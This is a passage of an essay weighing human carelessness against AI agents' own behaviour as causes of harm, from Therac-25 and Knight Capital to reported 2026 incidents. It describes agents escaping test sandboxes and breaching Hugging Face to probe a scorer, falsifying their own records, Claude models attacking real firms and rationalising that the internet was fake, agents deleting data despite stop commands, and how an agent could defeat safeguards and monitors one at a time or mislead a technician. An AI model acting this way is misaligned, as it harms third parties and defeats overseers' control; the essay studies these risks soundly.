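The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. A typical single dose was about 200 rads, but some of these patients received 15,000 or more. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found faults in the software, including one that appeared only when an operator corrected a prescription quickly. They also found that AECL had left out the hardware interlocks that protected patients on its earlier machine, and relied on software instead. AECL had not considered software errors in its safety analysis. The machine stopped so often, with such cryptic messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to carry on. When hospitals reported injuries, AECL told them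 that an overdose was impossible.

Knight Capital, the trading firm whose software ran out of control for 45 minutes in August 2012, made a more ordinary mistake. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician updating eight servers missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and new orders triggered it. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new program from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The loss was first reported as $440 million, and the Commission later put it at more than $460 million.

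Human carelessness explains both disasters well. Knight's software kept sending orders because the part of the program that should have signalled when to stop no longer did so. But AI agents can look for a way round an obstacle, which neither of these systems could do.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a test called ExploitGym to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a piece of secret text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be sealed off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

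The agents got out and, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In May an agent in training, given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach, tried to get online through an internal store of software packages. Other agents began leaving one another notes in the store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed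 it, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

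The test itself was also partly to blame. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that many of these might be impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the difference may arise because agents that fail keep working, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the board.

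Up to this point, the case resembles Knight's ignored emails. But in early July OpenAI's staff blocked the faulty routes into the store, withdrew the shared password from new work and started again with an empty store. By 8 July new agents had set up another message board by a different method, and they soon got out through a flaw nobody had known about. The agents' aims matter because they had looked for another way in.

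Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

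The agents mainly wanted a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the right flag without using the intended flaw, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 listed getting information about the scorer or access to it among their reasons. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents would have received full marks if they had just submitted their flags.

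Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well have been right about the agent's purpose, but the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read contradict the report about what the agents knew. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. Hardly any considered telling a human about the attack, and none did.

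The agents showed little sign of an ego. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others. One, which had a large budget left, hesitated before agreeing. Many of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of passing, which makes their choice less selfless, but a system that valued its own continuation above all would hardly have volunteered.

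The agents' helpfulness is harder to reconcile with the idea that they were only doing their jobs. Nobody had asked them to help other agents with their tasks, yet 21 of the 100 gave helping as a reason for joining the attack. Having a goal that nobody assigned is an outward sign of a will. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and the habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. That seems more likely than spontaneous comradeship, though it means that training had given the agents an aim that nobody chose.

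The evidence that the agents were not hostile is also weaker than it looks. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving humans, but not for hostility towards people. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the search, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They also warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

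### Anthropic's unsealed tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

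Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. A research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

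Anthropic at first judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and said it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own. That account fit the claim about human carelessness almost perfectly, because people had left access open and told the models there was nothing to reach.

Anthropic has since changed its mind about part of this, saying in a longer assessment that it relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same computer output without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now faults its models for biased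 reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justifies going on, and for recklessness, meaning that they are willing to do harm to finish a task.

It also found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. It still reports finding no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic is judging its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

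| Case | What people did or failed to do | What the system was pursuing | Evidence of hostility or self-regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | AECL left out hardware interlocks, ignored software in its safety analysis and dismissed reports of injuries | Nothing: it carried out faulty instructions | None |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff missed one server, had no second check and overlooked 97 emails | Nothing: it carried out faulty instructions | None |
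| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI set some tasks that were probably impossible, let alarms pass and restarted its tests after a compromise | A passing score, and sometimes other agents' success | None reported, though Wijk and colleagues did not search for hostility; some agents gave up their own runs |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular left the internet open, told the models it was closed and set no limits on targets | The flag in a hacking exercise | None, in Anthropic's own assessment |

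### Taking away one cause at a time

One way to test whether a factor caused an accident is to ask whether the accident would have happened without it. If AECL and Knight had done their work properly, patients would have received their normal doses and Knight would have kept its money. The test can't be applied to the machines' aims, because they had none.

The breaches of 2026 also would not have happened without human errors. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the tests had been sealed off as intended. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the agents escaped through a flaw unknown even to the software's maker, and failing to fix an unknown flaw isn't negligence. But OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the store, and it let new agents use a repaired version two days later. If it had kept the tests closed until it understood what the agents had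 been doing, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face that week.

ExploitGym's instructions made clear that only the intended flaw counted. If people had made all the same mistakes but the agents had obeyed those instructions and stayed within their authority, the agents would have failed at an impossible task and Hugging Face would have been unaffected.

It is harder to establish what Claude was allowed to do, because Anthropic had told it to break into something without saying what was off limits. The company therefore reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented that breach. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when given stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Human vagueness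 explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's, which owed more to the model's own habits. The research model's restraint was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same kind of faulty set-up and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The human error was the same for all of them, so the difference came from the models. OpenAI varied the set-up instead of the model. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when the company used the instructions and software it gives its customers. Neither experiment reproduces a real attack, but together they suggest that changing either the model or the set-up people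 give it can make a large difference.

A case from the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to involving no human error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, without its usual cyber safeguards, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Someone could still call the decision to let such a model online careless, but the access was not an accident.

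These results make it impossible to say what percentage of the harm comes from carelessness. Suppose ten breaches each needed both an unguarded route and an agent that would take it. Closing the routes would have prevented all ten, and so would using agents that stopped at the boundary, so people and systems would each account for 100% of the harm. In the Therac-25 and Knight Capital cases, by contrast, people alone account for the harm.

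### Blame and cause

If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the open gate and the dog's temper are both causes, but only the man is to blame, because only he could foresee the danger and can answer for what he did. An AI agent may be in much the same position as the dog. Unlike a dog, it can write that an attack is unethical, but nobody has shown that it can bear responsibility for going ahead with one. Anthropic said in July that many factors had contributed to its incidents and that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The two statements are consistent, because something can contribute to harm without being responsible for it.

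O'Reilly's essay treats blame and cause as the same thing. He argues that because some human will have enabled a destructive robot, "the real culprit will be ourselves". That may be right about blame, but it is an incomplete account of the causes, and somebody who acts on it will correct the human carelessness and do nothing about the AI's behavior. His worry that people will use AI to avoid responsibility for their own mistakes is fair. But OpenAI's agents can be a cause of the breach without excusing the staff who let the test continue, just as the operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer has to answer for leaving it running.

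A defender of the carelessness claim can argue that careless training gave the agents their bad habits in the first place. OpenAI's report gives this argument some support. In training, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to get at the original, copied it, and received a high score. Another agent's tools did not let it change the time on a social media post, so it gave itself control of a computer to do so. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the improvised message board, so the model may have learned a habit because of an early lapse and had the chance to use it because of a later one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's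 conclusion that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

Samuel argued the same way when he traced a program's intentions to its programmer. This accurately describes where the fault began, but the system is still one of the causes. A brittle bolt causes a crash even if a careless foundry made it brittle, and investigators still have to find any other brittle bolts.

It is also unclear whether the training was careless. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but cannot be sure of catching every one at the scale on which it trains. Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. It found examples in the training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. By the standard of a competent person with the knowledge available, a company is hardly negligent for failing to correct an error that it still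 can't find after a deliberate search. It might be negligent for building and testing systems whose habits it doesn't understand, as many people would say, but that is an objection to how the whole industry works rather than to specific lapses such as overlooked servers and ignored emails.

### What the incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The total doesn't show how much of the rise came from worse behaviour, wider use or more interest from journalists. The entries also include deliberate abuse, such as faked intimate images of real people. Because people can cause harm on purpose, a high count of human causes would not by itself support the claim about carelessness.

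Databases also tend to record the first explanation available. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with an entry on Anthropic's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official views. The summary attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and dates them from April to July. Anthropic's later assessment added the January case and also found fault with the models. Anyone who counted causes from the earlier entry would have attributed all the breaches to human error. This bias is probably common, because an engineer can find an open network connection in a day, but it took weeks of experiments to find out why a model used it.

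Other incidents never reach a database because nobody notices them. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest case then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Organisations that keep poor records will add few incidents to the count, so careless ones may look safer than they are.

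Even with a complete count of incidents, the rate would depend on which runs were included. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of them led to the breaches, a rate of about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same breaches plus the January one. That made seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, though they describe almost the same events. Both are far below the 80% that Mythos 5 reached in the simulated exercise, because most runs never gave a model both the opportunity and a reason to take it.

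### What past incidents can't show

People know about these breaches because the agents left evidence, and more capable systems might leave less. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, but the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI's agents learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Every example the researchers found was a small, obvious test aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

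No one knows how far the agents at Hugging Face would have gone. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process shut them down by chance, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. The inquiry's terms also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

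People slipped up in nearly every known case, but this is weak evidence about future cases, because how big a mistake it takes to cause harm depends on the system. The Knight failure required a technician to miss a server during an update. The Claude case required an open connection. The OpenAI case required only that the agents had a path to shared software with a flaw nobody had discovered. A system better at finding such flaws could exploit smaller oversights, eventually including ones that no competent administrator would have noticed. Those oversights would not count as carelessness, even though investigators could still point to something a person might have done differently.

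But more capable models don't necessarily behave worse. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, and Anthropic suspects that changes in training were responsible. It is cautious about the result because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. We can't confirm that from the record so far, which contains only the incidents that somebody caught.

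## Could common-sense precautions prevent the harm?

Human lapses contributed to nearly every known incident. Some sceptics think it would be enough for everyone who uses AI to test it first, limit its access, keep backups and have somebody ready to switch it off.

### Brakes and safety culture

In his 2019 chapter on Wiener's book, Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before using and keep adjusting for safety. He thinks people who predict doom forget what such habits achieved in the last century. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated very high numbers of deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. As these societies came to value life more highly, their governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with many regulations, devices and design changes. Pinker says that industrial, domestic and transport death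 rates have fallen by "more than 95 (and often 99) percent" since their peaks. He finds it absurd to suppose that the same societies will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines, and he advises against building a malevolent, tamperproof computer.

LeCun was equally confident in the Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. That is true, he said, but why would anyone be so stupid as to leave out the brakes? He gave five reasons not to worry:

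1. A robot's interest in protecting itself ends when its task does.
2. Designers can write safeguards into its objective.
3. They can add more safeguards later, when it does something bad that nobody foresaw.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack, and the attacker needn't be clever, since a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

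Pinker meant the later items as fallbacks, so his case doesn't depend on any one of them being perfect. He also expected mistakes, and pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Seat belts are an awkward example for him, because he had just asked who would leave out the brakes, and intelligent engineers left out seat belts for a long time. But they eventually added them, which is his point about learning from accidents.

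### How far accident deaths fell

Pinker's figures are less impressive than his summary of them. In *The Enlightenment Is Working*, Pinker (2018) wrote that over a century Americans became 99% less likely to die in a plane crash, 96% less likely to die in a car accident and 95% less likely to die at work. The risk of death dropped by 92% for fires, 90% for drowning, 88% for pedestrians hit by vehicles and 59% for falls. Only the drop for plane crashes reached 99%, and car accidents were the only other category above 95%.

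The size of the fall also depends on the measure. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, American road deaths per mile fell by 93% between 1923 and 2023, but deaths per head have fallen by only 56% since their peak in 1937. Driving became much safer, but people drove much more, and total deaths rose from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023. Similarly, if AI agents became 95% less likely to cause an accident on each task, but people gave them 100 times as many tasks, there would be five times as many accidents.

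Pinker's figure for deaths at work is well supported. *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives a rate of 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives 2.9 for 2024, about 95% lower, though the two counts use different methods. Some of the fall came from changes in the kinds of work Americans do, so the death rate within a single industry, such as mining, is a fairer test of safety measures. Miners' death rate fell by about 92%, from 329 per 100,000 in 1911–15 to 25 in 1996–97. Mine operators improved ventilation, covered coal dust with rock dust to keep it from igniting, and brought in electrical equipment that was safe to use around methane. Explosions in coal mines killed an average of 477 people a year in 1906–10 and fewer than three a year by the early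 1990s, a far steeper fall than the shrinking workforce can explain.

The claim about domestic deaths is the weak one. The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Sector* shows that since 2005 more Americans have died of preventable injuries at home than on the roads, mainly because of drug overdoses and falls among older people. The council's *Standardized Rates* shows that the age-adjusted death rate from all preventable injuries fell by only 48% between 1903 and 2024, and its *Deaths by Cause* shows that the unadjusted rate has risen by 71% since 1992. Shortform's *Is the World Safe?*, a guide to Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, says that Pinker acknowledges overdoses as an exception. That is reasonable, since an overdose is unlike a fall from a ladder, but the exception is important because a person with an addiction has a reason to get past the safety cap.

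With that correction, Pinker still has good evidence that ordinary precautions can defeat a familiar hazard.

### The ordinary precautions, one by one

In the invented laboratory, a technician told an AI agent to free disk space, and it deleted the only copy of ten years of measurements. Real agents have made similar mistakes, which show what each precaution can and can't do.

Testing before release catches only the faults that appear in tests. If the laboratory had tried the agent on a spare server, someone might have noticed that it deleted large folders nobody had opened lately. But a spare server probably holds nothing irreplaceable, so the same deletion might have looked like a success. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who researches AI safety at Meta, let an agent manage her email after it had worked properly on a test account. In her real inbox it deleted and archived hundreds of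 messages despite her commands to stop, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (*Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*). Even a realistic test can miss a rare fault. An agent that does something disastrous in 3% of jobs has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

Limited permissions block any action outside them, whatever the agent's reason for trying it. If the agent could have deleted files only from the temporary folder, the measurements would have been safe. But useful work needs some permissions, and when deleting the temporary files frees too little space, the technician has to grant more. A permission may also cover more than people realise. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped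 a startup's database*, reports that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login details and assumed its command would affect only the staging area, where developers try out changes, but its access token also worked on the live system.

Separation means letting the agent work on a copy, which protects the original as long as nothing connects the two. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to repair copies of his files and leave the live files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. While clearing that folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. The laboratory could use a copy only to rehearse the deletion, because deleting copied data frees no space on the real disk.

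Backups can work even when nobody foresaw the fault, but they have to be recent and out of reach of whatever destroys the original. PocketOS's cloud provider kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both in nine seconds. PocketOS still had a three-month-old copy, and Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. The developer Alexey Grigorev lost 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups, until Amazon helped restore them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that he now plans to test regularly whether he can restore his database. A backup can restore only what was copied, so it can't make a leaked secret private again or undo a radiation overdose.

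Human approval can stop an irreversible act before it happens. PocketOS's agent broke a written rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Such a rule works only if the agent follows it. A confirmation step in the cloud provider's software would have held up the command until a person agreed, but there was none. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs any destructive command himself. In the laboratory, a request to delete a folder that nobody had opened for months would go to the technician, who might not know what was in it either. It would need to go to the scientist who took the measurements, with a note that no other copy existed. If requests came forty times a day, people would soon approve them without reading them, much as the Therac-25's operators got used to pressing a key to continue.

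Monitoring works best on damage that builds up slowly. The agent in TechRadar's case deleted about 500 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to intervene, which is the problem Wiener worried about. Software can react faster, for example by halting any process that deletes more than 1,000 files in a minute, but that limit wouldn't protect ten years of measurements stored in three files. Monitoring may do more to prevent later accidents than to stop one in progress. Amodei wants AI companies to watch their models in real use and publish the problems they find, so that other companies can look for the same ones.

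An off switch limits ongoing harm if someone reaches it in time. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would clear up the junk that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the model tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, where he kept his work. The test correctly marked the directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late. Yue's commands to stop weren't really an off switch because, unlike cutting off an agent's power or access, they worked only if the agent obeyed them.

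Guillemot's case also shows that precautions can create risks. Anthropic's software had flagged the script as risky and switched to a less capable model. According to Tom's Hardware, that switch probably contributed to the mistake.

A recent backup that the agent couldn't reach would have reduced each of these accidents to a nuisance. So the claim that common-sense precautions could prevent the harm is right about lost data, and backups are cheap.

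### When safeguards fail together

Where no single precaution is good enough, engineers combine several. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards against dangerous deletions, and each misses one dangerous case in 20. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, then all three miss together in

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

of dangerous cases. This is why mediocre safeguards can add up to an excellent system.

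Now suppose that in one case in 100 a shared error disables all three at once. For example, an agent's permissions, the approval requests and the monitor might all rely on the same list of important folders, and somebody might have left a folder off the list. The chance that a dangerous case gets through is then

1/100 + 99/100 × 1/8,000 ≈ 0.0101,

or about one in 99. In 10,000 dangerous cases, the laboratory would expect about 101 losses rather than one or two.

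Improving the individual safeguards would hardly help. Even if each missed only one case in 100, the shared error would still let about one case in 100 through. Adding a fourth safeguard that used the same list would make no noticeable difference either. But halving the rate of the shared error would nearly halve the losses, and so would adding a fourth safeguard that missed half of all cases, as long as its misses were unrelated to the list. A disconnected drive with a copy of the whole disk would be better still.

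PocketOS had a shared error of this kind, because its live data and newer backups were on one volume. Amodei worries that many AI systems may not keep one another in check the way people do, because AI companies use similar training methods, which "may fail in a correlated way", and many systems may even derive from a handful of underlying models. LeCun's idea of a second machine to neutralise the first is therefore less reassuring if both have the same blind spot, as Mythos 5 and Anthropic's monitor did.

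### Asking a person who makes mistakes

Human approval and the off switch work best if the machine has no reason to bypass them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would leave a decision to a person. The robot in their game can take an action at once, bypassing the person. It can also switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Like the uncertain version of Russell's coffee robot, its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether this action is good for them.

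Suppose it gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person stops the action in exactly those cases where it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person decides wrongly, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

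0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the person is wrong three times in ten, waiting yields 3, so asking is still worthwhile, but if they decide by tossing a coin, it yields 1, which is worse than not asking. If they approve every request unread, waiting yields 2, the same as not asking.

With these stakes, a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad gains by waiting only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the person has to be wrong less than 5% of the time. So the more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to accept correction, whether or not its confidence is justified. Sometimes a robot should refuse correction, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking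 to preschool switch it off. But an overconfident robot would also refuse correction from a competent adult.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure of itself, because a robot that doubts everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn about the action only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and describes the patterns the original paper assumed as typically unrealistic.

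All of this starts from a robot that wants what is best for the person, and engineers would first have to build one.

### What tests can't show

Pinker's argument relies heavily on testing. He calls the doom scenarios self-refuting partly because they need people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and idiotic enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that nobody will run tests, but sensible people can run tests and still get the wrong answer.

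Amodei says that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault that arises in training may not show up in tests or small-scale use. He calls pre-release testing "not firm ground" because a model may recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real jobs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests would then show a rate of only 1%. Running ten times as many would make that figure more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

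This may happen because developers corrected the model's behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, without the model plotting anything. But Amodei also worries that a misaligned model could behave well to hide its intentions, and the test results would look the same in both cases.

One remedy is to look inside a model as well as test its behaviour. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a weak part that will fail next month. Anthropic already checks the internals of new models for signs of deception before releasing them. In principle, this could reveal what a model would do in a situation that nobody can stage. It is also likely to fail for different reasons than a behavioural test, so it may add more protection than a second behavioural test would. Amodei wants it to be one of several independent methods.

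### Accidents that people can survive

The safety record that Pinker admires came largely from learning from disasters. In December 1907, an explosion in a coal mine at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys. According to the CDC, public reaction led to a 1910 law that set up the US Bureau of Mines. About 103,000 more miners died at work between 1911 and 1997. A 1969 law gave federal inspectors much greater powers, and the death rate in coal mining fell by about half over the next few years. The process was slow and deadly, but it worked because each disaster left plenty of people alive to change the rules.

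The deletions of 2026 were accidents of this kind, and they did little harm. Grigorev drew up better procedures within days or weeks of losing his data, and other developers can copy them. Pinker could add that engineers develop AI in small steps, so minor failures should come first and alert them to the risk of major ones.

That is a reasonable expectation for faults that grow gradually. Amodei thinks other faults may appear suddenly, because an AI system can do many more things, including hiding its actions, once it becomes more powerful than people. If a fault first appeared then, there would be no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from. But nobody has shown that such a sudden change will happen.

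The number of chances for failure also matters. A safeguard with a 99.9% chance of working for a year is excellent protection for a database. But if 1,000 organisations each rely on one, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail during the year. Society can absorb and learn from a failure that loses one company's bookings, but the same safeguard would be far too unreliable if a single failure could be catastrophic for everyone.

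### Faults and opponents

Most of the precautions in Pinker's record protect people from hazards that may be deadly but don't respond to being controlled. Methane, for example, doesn't look for gaps in the ventilation. The same safeguards may be much weaker against an AI system whose goal gives it a reason to get past them.

Suppose a farmer locks all but one of a field's 20 gates. A sheep that pushes against one gate at random gets out one time in 20, but a goat that tries every gate always gets out. The farmer's precautions are the same in both cases, but the one-in-20 failure rate applies only to the sheep.

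Three safeguards give much less protection if an agent can work on them one at a time. Suppose an agent keeps varying its approach, and each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of beating any given safeguard. If it has to beat all three at once, it needs 8,000 attempts on average. But if it can tell which safeguard stopped it and keep what worked against the others, it needs only about 60, which software can make very quickly. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July, when they found a new way out after staff had closed the old ones.

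Suppose the laboratory's agent pursues free disk space in this way and treats every refusal as an obstacle. It might behave well on the spare server because it has worked out that nothing there counts. If it lacked permission to delete the measurements, it might look for an administrator's password. It could tell the technician that the measurements are obsolete duplicates, and delete them in batches too small to trigger the monitor. The disconnected drive would still save the data, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on anyone's judgement of what the agent says. But the laboratory has to connect the drive to update it, and the agent can reach the copy while it is connected. To do this, the agent would need only a badly specified objective and some skill at planning, not an ego or a grievance.

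Some of the precautions on LeCun's list would work better than others against such a system. A safeguard written into the objective is the best protection if it is correct, because the system then has no reason to look for a way around it. Adding a safeguard later is harder if the system can foresee the change and prevent it. Physical attack should work on a machine in one room, but less well on software that has copied itself to many servers. The comparison with a virus also gives reason for concern, because viruses copy themselves and are therefore hard to get rid of.

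The guard machine is the only precaution on the list that would actively oppose a dangerous AI. LeCun said it would act as a police force with authority only over AI systems. When Bengio suggested that future systems might foil people's attempts to set their objectives, LeCun replied that equally powerful AI could set the objectives instead. He compared this to a training method in which one network produces imitations and another, called the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. Bengio objected that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the other network continues, he said, the other network ends up producing the same kind of output repeatedly. Presumably the discriminator classifies that output as real. A guard machine would therefore have to keep learning as fast as the system it guarded against, and people would have to be sure of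 the guard's objective too. Amodei adds that some technologies favour the attacker, in which case well-behaved systems may not be able to stop even a small number of bad ones.

Machine motive still matters to someone who blames every accident on human carelessness. They may be right to blame people who fail to prepare for a system that works around its safeguards, but they can't say what being careful requires until they find out what the system is pursuing. A child-resistant cap on a bottle of painkillers is a sensible precaution in a house with a toddler, but it won't protect an adult who is addicted to the pills.

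## Are the precautions taken in practice?

The developers who lost data to AI agents in 2026 presumably all knew about backups. People do not always take precautions they know about, so the claim that precautions can prevent the danger needs evidence that people take them as well as evidence that they work.

### The argument about stupidity

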